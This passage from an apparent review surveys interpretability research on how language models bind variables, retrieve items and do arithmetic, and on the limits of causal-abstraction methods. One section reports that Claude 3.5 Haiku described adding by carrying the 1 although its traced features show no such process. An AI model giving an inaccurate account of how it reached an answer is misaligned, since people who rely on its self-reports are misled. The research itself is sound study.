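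They propose that three kinds of attention head work in sequence. In the early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* replace tokens with variables. At the second "iac", one of these heads attends to the first "iac" because the tokens match. It then copies mainly the earlier token's position, rather than the token itself. Its output roughly means "same as the first item", which is all that A means in this puzzle. If the line were "ilege ^ iac ^ iac", the head would attend to the second item and write B.

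In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* continue the pattern. At the final "^", where the model has to produce an answer, they attend to the third item of each complete line and copy the variable they find there, A. The model has now predicted that an A comes next, but not which token A stands for.

In the later layers, *retrieval heads* turn the variable back into a token. They use A as a query to find the item with that role in the unfinished line, which is "ks", and copy it to the output. This is similar to indirection, in which a computer program follows a variable's address to the stored value.

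### Swapping activations between prompts

The main evidence for these stages comes from causal mediation analysis. Researchers run a model on two prompts, save one component's output from the first run, and insert it at the same point in the second. If the answer changes as their hypothesis predicts, the component carries the information they were testing for.

Yang and colleagues chose pairs of prompts with the same tokens and the same correct answer but different rules:

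| Rule | Complete lines | Unfinished line | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

Suppose researchers take the output of the symbol abstraction heads at the third items of the ABB prompt and insert it into the ABA prompt. If those heads represent variables, the model should continue "ks ixe" by the ABB rule and answer "ixe". That isn't the right answer to either prompt, so the edit can't have worked by copying an answer from the ABB prompt.

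They measured the effect of each edit as

$$s=\big[\ell'(\text{ixe})-\ell'(\text{ks})\big]-\big[\ell(\text{ixe})-\ell(\text{ks})\big]$$

where *ℓ* is the model's score for a token before it converts scores into probabilities, and *ℓ′* is the score after the edit. If the model at first favours "ks" by 3 points and then favours "ixe" by 1, *s* is 4.

The edits had their effects in the layers the hypothesis predicted. Edits at the third items worked in the early layers, and edits at the final position worked in the middle layers. To find the retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues used two prompts with the same rule but the last two tokens swapped, and the effect appeared in the later layers. They also disabled heads, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they started with the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to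 disable almost every head in the model to get the same result.

The researchers then looked for the three kinds of head in 12 other models. All the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models they tested were almost perfect given ten examples, and all had the three kinds of head in the expected order. The smallest of these models has 2 billion parameters. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads. So the mechanism and the ability occur together, at least in these model families.

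More examples seem to strengthen the mechanism rather than create it. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, Wessel traced the three stages in three model families and found that they already work when accuracy is still low. With a single example, accuracy was 17%, but inserting activations from prompts with a different number of examples raised it to 88%.

### How abstract the variables are

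Yang and colleagues found that the outputs of the symbol abstraction heads and symbolic induction heads mostly reflected the variable but also kept some information about the token. The heads therefore don't represent pure variables, which would give the same output whichever tokens filled the pattern. To test whether part of the output was still fully abstract, the researchers trained a decoder to tell ABA from ABB using one set of tokens and tested it on completely different ones. It was over 98% accurate. This is good evidence that part of the output doesn't depend on the tokens, although the decoder only had to distinguish two rules.

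Another reading is that A and B are just places in a line rather than abstract variables. The whole procedure could be to find which place the third item was copied from, then copy from the same place in the new line. Some of Yang and colleagues' results fit this reading. They tested how symbolic induction heads choose where to attend in four-item patterns such as AABA and ABCB, and found that the heads' queries and keys mainly represented an item's place in its line, not the variable that came before it.

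Copying whatever token is at a given position is still an operation over variables in Marcus's sense, because it works for any token. It is less general than the method used by the hand-built network of Smolensky and colleagues, whose variables could stand for strings of any length. When string lengths vary, the same role can begin at the third symbol in one example and the fifth in another, so a fixed position isn't enough to identify it. Running the same causal tests on puzzles with variable-length strings would show whether the variables in Llama are more than fixed positions.

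Eric Todd and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that a few attention heads produce function vectors, which represent the task a prompt sets, such as giving a word's opposite. Yang and colleagues found that the heads that matter for function vectors are nearly the same as their symbolic induction heads (the two scores had a correlation of 0.86) and overlap only slightly with ordinary induction heads (0.11). An eliminativist could say that the model has a vector for "copy the first item" and that calling it a variable adds nothing. The two descriptions make the same predictions for the ABA puzzle.

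Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in two other tasks, letter-string analogies and verbal analogies based on synonyms and antonyms. Heads that were important for ABA puzzles tended to be important for letter strings too, but the correlations with verbal analogies were lower, and some were negative. The program for family relations applies every rule with a single matching procedure, whereas these models seem to use one strategy but partly different heads for different relations.

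### Binding two people to two countries

Retrieval heads can find "ks" only if the model has somehow linked "ks" to A. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studied this kind of link using short texts about people and places. For example, the model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and has to answer "Bangkok" when asked for Bob's city. The model can't have learned the pairing in training, because it is new in each text.

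They found that the model gives both members of a pair the same label, which they call a binding ID. Alice and France get one label, and Bob and Thailand get another. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches Bob's. The labels are vectors, and the model attaches them by addition. If *f*(*a*) is the vector for a country and *b*(*k*) is the label for pair *k*, the model's vector at that country is approximately

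$$f(a)+b(k)$$

The same holds for people, with their own set of label vectors. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging over many texts. They could then swap labels by adding the difference to one item and subtracting it from the other. This is how often the 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an earlier model from Meta, still answered in line with the original text:

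| Labels swapped | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' | 0% | 3% |
| The people's | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of labels made the model put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping both sets restored the original pairing, as expected if only the match between labels matters. Adding random vectors of the same length changed almost nothing. Feng and Steinhardt also altered the model's information about where each token was in the text, and its answers hardly changed, so the label is stored in the item's vector.

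Adding labels within a single vector would not solve the binding problem, because the sum would be the same whichever country had which label. A transformer can use plain addition because it keeps a separate vector for every token. Yang and colleagues assume that their own variables work the same way, and they note that the mechanism depends on these separate vectors. Part of the solution is therefore built into the architecture.

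Binding IDs are quite general. Feng and Steinhardt found them in every sufficiently large model of two families, Pythia and LLaMA. In texts with three pairs, the researchers replaced the binding IDs with ones from other kinds of text. Accuracy was 80% with binding IDs from texts about fruit and 71% with those from texts about coloured shapes, compared with 88% with those from the original kind of text and 33% for guessing. But models don't always use binding IDs. In one question-answering task, they seemed to attach the answer directly to the entity.

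The labels are also continuous. Mixtures of two labels often work as new labels, and when two labels are too close together, the model confuses the pairs and its accuracy falls to about 50%. Similar names would make no difference to a symbolic program.

### Retrieval from a long list

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of up to 20 pairs, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam", which are harder to keep apart than two or three. They propose that models combine three methods to answer a question like "What does Joe love?" In positional retrieval, which was the prevailing explanation, the model works out that Joe is in the second clause and then fetches the food from that clause. In lexical retrieval, it looks for the food bound to the name "Joe". In reflexive retrieval, it has already obtained a pointer to the word "jam" and follows it.

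To tell these apart, they designed pairs of prompts for which each method predicts a different answer. In one prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They took the vector at the last token of the Ann question and inserted it into the Tim question, just before the model would retrieve its answer:

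| What the inserted vector specifies | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The second clause | jam |
| Whatever goes with "Ann" | ale |
| The word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

With 20 clauses, position almost entirely determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from clauses close to the right place, which suggests that the model used position to locate clauses only roughly. The other two methods were much more exact.

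A pointer to "pie" and the answer "pie" have the same effect in this test, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt to say that Ann loves cod, which the first prompt doesn't mention. The vector inserted at the same layer no longer made the model give the second prompt's answer. The vector inserted one layer later, after retrieval, made it answer "cod". So the earlier vector held a pointer whose target was missing from the first prompt.

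Reflexive retrieval follows from the design of transformers, in which attention only reaches backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain "tea", because "tea" comes later. Searching the names for one bound to "tea" therefore can't answer the question "Who loves tea?", and the model needs another way to get back to "Tim".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarized the mixture in an equation for the score of clause *i*:

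$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i=i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i=i_R]$$

The first term is a bell curve centred on the clause that positional retrieval picks out, and is wider in the middle of the list. Each term in square brackets is 1 for the clause that lexical or reflexive retrieval picks out and 0 for the others. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the equation's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Exact positional retrieval alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every clause the same probability. The researchers found a similar mixture in nine models with up to 72 billion parameters.

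### Whether these mechanisms are symbolic

Language models most clearly pass the test of variable binding. Their links between roles and fillers are temporary and work for arbitrary items, including tokens that have probably never occurred together. Roles are also largely independent of their fillers, since the same binding IDs work for people and countries in one text and for fruit in another.

The results on discreteness are mixed. Lexical and reflexive retrieval pick out one clause, as a program would, but positional retrieval and binding IDs are graded. A program that searches a list by name finds the tenth item as reliably as the first, whereas limitivism predicts errors that cluster near the right clause, as these do. An implementationalist could answer that people also remember the beginning and end of a list best, yet nobody takes this as proof that they lack symbols.

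These experiments barely test compositional structure, because the patterns have three or four items and the lists are flat. In "Ann loves the pie that Tim baked", the object of "loves" is a phrase with its own parts, and a symbol system must be able to bind a variable to that whole phrase as easily as to "pie".

Yang and colleagues argue that their results contradict two views: that language models only retrieve approximate matches from their training data, and that networks need built-in symbol processing to reason abstractly. They also see some vindication of Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the networks seem to acquire these abilities only by developing their own symbol processing. The word "only" is hard to justify from this evidence. Any system that solves ABA puzzles with random tokens must contain something that ignores which tokens they are, so finding such a component is not surprising,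 but the experiments show how it works. In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that the model more likely implements an approximate version of the three stages. In the later version, they leave this question open.

### Matching any network to any program

A more general objection concerns what it means for a network to implement a program. Researchers often use a definition called causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for studies of networks' internals. To apply it, they run the program on one input, but set an internal variable to the value it would have for a second input. They then make the corresponding swap in the network. The network counts as implementing the program if its answer matches the program's for every pair of inputs.

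Finding the part of the network that corresponds to the variable is difficult. It is rarely a single neuron, so researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function *φ* that converts the activations into a new list of numbers, some of which represent the variable. The researchers swap those numbers and convert the list back into activations with *φ*⁻¹. They train *φ* to make the swaps give the program's answers as often as possible. In most studies, *φ* is linear, usually a rotation.

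Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if *φ* can be any reversible function, any network that solves a task implements any program that solves it. The proof assumes that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that for every possible output, some activations at that layer would produce it. These assumptions roughly hold for language models. Because the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can turn any swap into activations that produce the program's answer. The map then does the computation, and the network only has to output the result.

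They also showed that such maps can be trained in practice. Their program completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, and its single variable records which of the two names appears twice. They matched this program to Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. With a nonlinear map, the models gave the program's answer after 100% of swaps, even when their weights were random and they couldn't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a network that gives correct answers.

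Some restrictions make the claim informative again. If *φ* has to be linear, it can compute much less of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues found that the success of linear maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training but was sometimes higher, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. Another restriction is to test the map on new material, and the match failed when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data. Random networks are also a useful control, because a method that finds the program in random weights isn't measuring anything the network has learned.

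Requiring a linear map is reasonable only if models represent variables linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no case of a pretrained large language model storing a causally active variable nonlinearly. But researchers have found clearly nonlinear representations in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. Nonlinear representations in language models could also have gone unnoticed because most studies search only for linear ones. Sutter and colleagues have no general solution and recommend deciding case by case.

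### Parasite features

Linear maps can mislead too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding one neuron to a language model. The neuron records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman, but nothing reads it, so the model behaves exactly as before. Suppose the neuron's value is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and that another direction in the model controls the verb, with −1 giving "is" and 1 giving "are". Written as pairs, the activations are

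- "The man next to the counter": (−2, −1)
- "The woman next to the counter": (2, −1)

Both sentences continue with "is". If we swap the activations' components along the diagonal direction, halfway between the two axes, we add (2, 2) to the activation for the sentence about the man. The result is (0, 1), and the model writes "are". The subject's gender doesn't control whether the verb is plural, though the experiment seems to show that it does. The verb changes because the swap takes information from a neuron that has no effect on the model's output and puts it where it does have an effect.

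The extra neuron is imaginary, but real models have many directions that happen to distinguish one group of inputs from another. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained linear maps on real models and found parasite features of this kind in grammatical agreement and in two-digit addition. They conclude that a faithful account of a model must give the right answers after swaps, but giving them does not prove that an account is faithful.

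This is a smaller problem for the three-stage account and binding IDs than for studies that train a map. Yang and colleagues swapped the complete outputs of attention heads, and Feng and Steinhardt computed their labels from averages, so neither group trained a direction to produce the answers it was looking for. Swapping complete outputs is less precise, however, because a head's output can include information unrelated to the variable. Researchers can also test whether a model relies on a component by disabling it. Removing the imaginary gender neuron would change nothing, whereas Llama could no longer solve the puzzles without the heads that Yang and colleagues identified.

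## How models do arithmetic

Arithmetic is a good test case because everyone already knows the symbolic procedure. To add 36 and 59, a child adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, then adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9. The steps depend only on the digits and their columns, so the same few rules work for numbers of any length. The tensor product equations that McCoy and colleagues fitted to arithmetic problems described the numbers and their positions but not the calculation, which other researchers have looked for.

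### Addition as rotation

The best-understood case is a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 when it reaches 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It first memorized these pairs and, much later in training, began to get nearly all the others right.

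A clock adds modulo 12. At 8 o'clock the hour hand is 240° past the top, and seven hours later it has turned another 210°. The total is 450°, or one full turn plus 90°, so the hand points to 3. A network can store an angle as a point on a circle, using its cosine and sine, and add two angles with the identities

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

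For 240° and 210°, the cosines are −0.5 and −0.87, and the sines are −0.87 and −0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, which is the point at 90°. The network can then pick an answer by scoring each hour by the cosine of its angle from this point. The 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and the 9 on the opposite side scores −1.

If the network placed all 113 numbers in order around one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a little noise would cause mistakes. The network instead uses five circles and places the number *a* at the angle 2π*ka*/113 on each, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. On the circle where *k* is 14, the neighbours score only 0.71. An answer that is wrong by eight still scores 0.998 there, because eight steps make almost one full turn, but it scores −0.99 on the circle where *k* is 35. Only the right answer scores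 1 on all five circles.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by editing the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network's predictions much worse, while removing all frequencies except those five slightly improved them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric solution in an image-generating network that adds numbers presented as pictures.

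The algorithm is exact because the identities hold for every pair of angles, and it works for pairs of numbers that the network never saw in training. But it doesn't use digits, columns or carries, and it only works for the 113 numbers in the network's vocabulary, while the school method works for numbers of any length.

### Numbers on a helix

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, and language models learn it from general text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right. They found that a model's vector for a number *a* is close to

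$$C\,\Big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100\,\Big]$$

where *C* is a fitted matrix. The first term places the number on a line according to its size. The others place it on four circles. On the circle with period 10, for example, 36 and 46 share a position because they end in the same digit. A line and a circle together make a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a generalized helix.

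To test whether the models use the helix, they ran GPT-J on sums such as 12 + 59 and replaced its vector for 12 with the helix formula's vector for 36. At the best layer, this raised the score of the new answer, 95 in this example, by an average of 7.2 points. Using GPT-J's own vector for the new number raised the score by 8.3 points, while using a polynomial formula with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

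Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models then add by rotation, much like the small network. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two helices to the last position, feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later feed-forward networks convert it into an answer. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, so the evidence for the number codes is stronger than the evidence for the rotation. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. Even one-layer transformers trained on modular addition sometimes learn a different algorithm, called "Pizza".

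### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models one neuron at a time and found instead that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each make some answers more likely. When Llama 3 8B completes "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to features such as an even first number or a particular remainder.

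These rules can find the answer only in combination. Suppose one neuron boosts numbers from 150 to 180, another boosts even numbers, and a third boosts numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 get all three boosts, and a neuron that boosts a lower range can then put 158 ahead.

In the second half of Llama 3 8B's layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to preserve most of the model's arithmetic performance. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to at least one heuristic on a list they had drawn up. They then disabled all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on problems to which the heuristic applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Accuracy fell much further when they disabled neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem. In Pythia,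 disabling 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

This is good evidence that the neurons matter in the way their labels suggest, but weaker evidence that the models have no algorithm. In Nanda and colleagues' network, 433 of the 512 neurons respond mainly to one of the five frequencies. Someone who studied them one at a time would find hundreds of crude rules about remainders, yet together they carry out an exact method. The helix and the heuristics may likewise partly describe the same thing. A neuron that takes input from the circle with period 10 will respond to particular last digits, and one that takes input from the line will respond to a range of numbers. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features play a part but think other features do too.

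The models' mistakes are better evidence for the bag of heuristics. When Llama 3 8B got a problem wrong, its heuristics together promoted the right answer slightly less strongly than when it got a problem right, though no fewer of them applied. A program for column addition has nothing that corresponds to this weaker support. But Llama 3 reads every number up to 999 as a single token, so it doesn't receive the separate digits that the school method needs. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

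### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and published the results in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on the inner workings of neural networks. They broke the model's activations into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and followed the influence of one feature on another. The calculation splits into two paths that run at the same time:

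- **Size.** Features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature that works like one entry in an addition table, and this leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model never needs to carry, because its estimate of the sum already includes the extra ten. But if the estimate were 88, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85.

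When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The features they had traced showed no such process. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and learned to add separately. The model's description is therefore poor evidence that it carries the 1 when it adds, though it shows that the model can describe the method taught in school.

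The model used the table entry for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" in many contexts. In one text, this feature was active at the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. The original feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to add about 39 minutes to a starting time that ended in 6. When the model calculated (4 + 5) × 3, features for 4 + 5 supplied the intermediate result, 9, and the model answered 27.

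This reuse resembles a subroutine that many programs call, and it is some of the best evidence for a symbolic reading of arithmetic in language models. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found similar reuse in three Llama 3 models, where many of the same neurons served bare sums, word problems and Python code. They took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the success to the failure. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. But the copied activations come from late layers, and many of the neurons respond to the result rather than to the numbers being added. The copying may therefore have supplied a finished answer, which would show that the formats share a way of expressing answers but not necessarily a way of calculating them.

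### The carry in longer sums

The school method works for numbers of any length, so two-digit sums hardly test it. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. The model reads and writes one digit at a time and writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to work out each carry before it has written the columns that produce it.

They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. The quantity flowing into the hundreds column is therefore

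$$\Phi=\frac{14}{10}+\frac{11}{100}=1.51$$

which rounds down to a carry of 1. If the model's estimate is slightly noisy, 1.51 is safe but 1.98 is not, because a small error could push it past 2. The model's off-by-one errors did cluster near whole numbers. The best fit was for noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05, which implies a wrong carry about a third of the time at 1.98 and almost never at 1.51.

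Wen and colleagues also pushed the model's final activations from one typical carry state towards the next, which changed the digit it wrote. This is weak evidence that the model uses a carry, since pushing the last layer from a typical "4" towards a typical "5" would probably change the digit anyway. The pattern of errors is more convincing, because it depends on columns to the right of the one being written.

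Larger models make similar mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several of them to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, except in a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that usually ran code. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one, the model lined up the numbers wrongly, as if one had extra zeros at the end. In the other, it carried when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10.

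Both look like the slips of someone who knows column addition. The carrying errors also seem to occur independently, so they accumulate with the number of borderline columns, as slips would over the moves of the Tower of Hanoi. That fits a correct procedure with an unreliable step. But a purely symbolic procedure would not be expected to fail more often on columns that sum to 9 or 10 than on those that sum to 4 or 16. A continuous estimate would, because 9 and 10 are close to the threshold for carrying. The errors therefore favour limitivism, at least for these 2025 models.

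A transformer can do better with different weights. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had an AI agent write new attention heads and neurons for addition directly into two small Qwen2.5 models. In all ten attempts, the edited model made no mistakes on test sums with numbers of up to 30 digits, even though the agent could try it only on numbers of up to 12 digits. Ordinary fine-tuning of the larger model on 25,600 sums gave 91.5% accuracy on numbers of up to 12 digits and 0% on numbers of 21 to 30 digits. Even the edited models don't quite follow the school method. They can fail when five to eight columns in a row each add up to 9, as in 444,445 + 555,555, because a carry from the right has to pass through all of them.

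Training can also produce a clear carry if the text format includes a position for it. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned multiplication with a space before each digit of the answer. The network represents the incoming carry at that space and uses it to predict the next digit. But the carry values lie along a ring, so they are not arbitrary labels.

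### Models that write out their steps

A model that writes out the steps of a sum can include the carry. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) compared three training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an openly documented model, on sums with two to six digits. The last stage used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers.

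Dalton first looked for a carry inside the model. Probes could predict the carry from the activations, but editing it there rarely worked. A successful edit would flip the carry between 0 and 1 and change only the digit in that column. The best method did this for 1.6% of 64 test pairs at the first stage and 12.5% at the last. The model might still have an internal carry in a place or form that the method missed.

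The written carry had a clearer effect. Dalton blocked the fully trained model's attention to two lines, the one where it worked out a carry and the next one, where it used the carry. This disrupted the answer significantly more than blocking two random lines, though it sometimes disturbed other digits too. Blocking only the second line disrupted the answer no more than blocking a random line, apparently because the model could recover the carry from the first. Models from all three stages of training also answered more accurately when given the fully trained model's written work than when given work from the earlier stages.

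A model that mentions carrying may or may not have used the carry to calculate its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku described a carry after it had already answered, and the carry played no part in the calculation that the researchers traced. Olmo writes the carry before it answers, and later steps seem to depend on it. Olmo's method is close to the old connectionist account of long multiplication.

### Having an algorithm and having the school algorithm

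Connectionists can point out that nobody gave these models rules for addition. Training produced features that work in parallel, many of them approximate, and errors become more likely near a threshold. Their strongest example may be the network that adds modulo 113, because its method is exact. It gets exact answers to new problems by rotating points on circles, though many people would take such answers as a sign of symbol manipulation. Its codes for numbers, like the weekday circles in language models, are not arbitrary, because the rotation works only if each number has the right angle.

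A defender of the symbolic reading can answer that an exact method for all pairs is what Marcus said older kinds of networks could not learn, and that some parts of language models are reusable, like the parts of a program. For example, the feature for 6 + 9 does the same job in a sum, a citation and a table. This supports the claim that models learn general operations, but those operations need not be the ones taught in textbooks. A network could implement a sound algorithm for addition that has no carry step.

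The school method has two parts, a memorized table for adding single digits and a procedure that applies the table column by column. Claude 3.5 Haiku has entries from the table, but for two-digit sums it estimates the size of the answer instead of using the procedure. For an implementationalist, the procedure matters more, because it extends a finite table to numbers of any length. The clearest sign of the procedure in a trained language model is Olmo's written work, where each carry is a token that the model can read again.

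## Training experiments on where symbol-like mechanisms come from

It is hard to tell from a finished model which part of its training produced a mechanism. Llama 3.1 70B has clear symbol abstraction heads and the GPT-2 models don't, but they also differ in size, design and training data. Researchers who train small networks from scratch can change one of these factors, hold the rest fixed and see whether the mechanism still appears. They can also save copies of the network during training to see what it did before the mechanism formed. However, these networks usually learn only a single artificial task.

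### Varied data and the ABA rule

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks on the ABA and ABB puzzles used to find the circuit in Llama. Each prompt contains one complete pattern and the first two items of another. For example, the right answer after "iac ilege iac, ks ixe" is "ks".

Their main network had the design of GPT-2 small. To find out whether it represented the roles A and B separately from the tokens that filled them, they edited its vectors at the third token, where the two rules first diverge. At each layer, they averaged the vector *z* at that token over 1,000 ABA prompts to get *e*_A, and over 1,000 ABB prompts to get *e*_B. On a new ABA prompt, they then replaced *z* with

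$$z' = z - e_A + e_B$$

The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network now gives the other rule's answer, such as "ixe" instead of "ks" in the example above. The averages come from many different tokens, so a high flip rate means that the network marks the role in much the same way whatever the tokens are.

| What varied | Least varied data | Flip rate | Most varied data | Flip rate |
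|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | close to 100% |
| Share of tokens that occur in only one role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Rules (vocabulary of 100) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The result for the number of examples is the least surprising. Networks trained on 200 examples also failed on new prompts, and a network can't be expected to represent a rule it hasn't learned.

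The result for roles is more informative, because those networks got nearly all ordinary test prompts right. If "iac" occurs only as A in training, a network can identify the rule as ABA when "iac" is in third place, without comparing "iac" with the earlier tokens. Li and Webb then swapped the roles, so that tokens that had occurred only as A in training now occurred as B. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed if every token had occurred in only one role in training. Networks with larger vocabularies still succeeded, even though the same shortcut had been available.

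Vocabulary size may matter because a network could learn every pattern separately when the vocabulary is small. With 50 tokens, there are only 4,900 possible complete patterns, and each appears about 400 times in two million training prompts. With 10,000 tokens, there are about 200 million patterns, most of which never appear in training. The result for rules is harder to interpret because the ten rules are patterns of five items, such as ABCBA, while the two rules have three items. The longer patterns may account for some of the difference.

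These networks reproduced only the beginning of Llama's circuit. Three early attention heads attended from the third token to the matching one and recorded its role, as Llama's symbol abstraction heads do. But the networks had no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads to apply the rule. The last position held the two tokens of the unfinished pattern in separate parts of the residual stream, one for A and one for B. Under the ABA rule, the middle layers rotated these parts so that the right token ended up where the output layer would read it, but they didn't do this under ABB. The evidence for the rotation is mainly the vectors' path from layer to layer, which is weaker than the evidence from edits. Li and Webb suspect that training on more varied rules would produce the rest of Llama's circuit, but they haven't tested this.

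### Networks without attention

Transformers have several features that look useful for handling symbols, and Li and Webb removed them one at a time. The flip rate stayed at 100% when each position had its own feed-forward weights, and when queries, keys and values all came from the same calculation. It fell to about 90% when a small network replaced the dot product that compares queries with keys.

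They also trained a plain multilayer perceptron, a network with no attention that takes in all the token vectors as one long list. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, though it needed about 40,000 training steps to reach full accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. Both designs also reached 100% on a second task, in which the network reads "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and has to answer "tall". There the edit swapped binding IDs, the labels that link the members of a pair. Li and Webb conclude that symbolic mechanisms result mainly from the diversity of the data rather than the architecture.

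However, the flip rate is less informative for the perceptron than for the transformer, because a perceptron has no separate vector for the third token and the edit changes its whole internal state. A successful flip shows that the network has a common signal for "the rule is ABB", which could work like a switch between two procedures. How the perceptron then picks out the right token is unknown.

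The tests also used only familiar tokens in new arrangements. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, studied tokens that never occur in training. In one of their tasks, the network learns from pairs such as AA and AB to tell "same" from "different", and then has to classify CC and CD. They proved that perceptrons trained by standard methods fail at such tasks however much data they get, as Marcus had argued in 1998. For an idealized one-layer transformer, they proved that the error is, with high probability, at most

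$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + C\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho}}$$

Here *n* is the number of examples, *δ* sets the acceptable chance of exceeding the bound, *C* is a constant, and *ρ* measures diversity. If every token in a vocabulary of *V* is equally likely to fill a pattern's *w* blanks, *ρ* is *V*/*w*. Adding examples shrinks the first term but not the second, which shrinks only when the tokens are more varied.

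The proof supports Li and Webb on the value of varied data but limits what they can conclude about architecture. A perceptron can learn to rearrange tokens from its training data, but it can't extend the rule to new tokens. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also proved that transformers with very long token vectors fail even to copy an unseen token to the output, and that adding one adjustable number per attention head fixes this.

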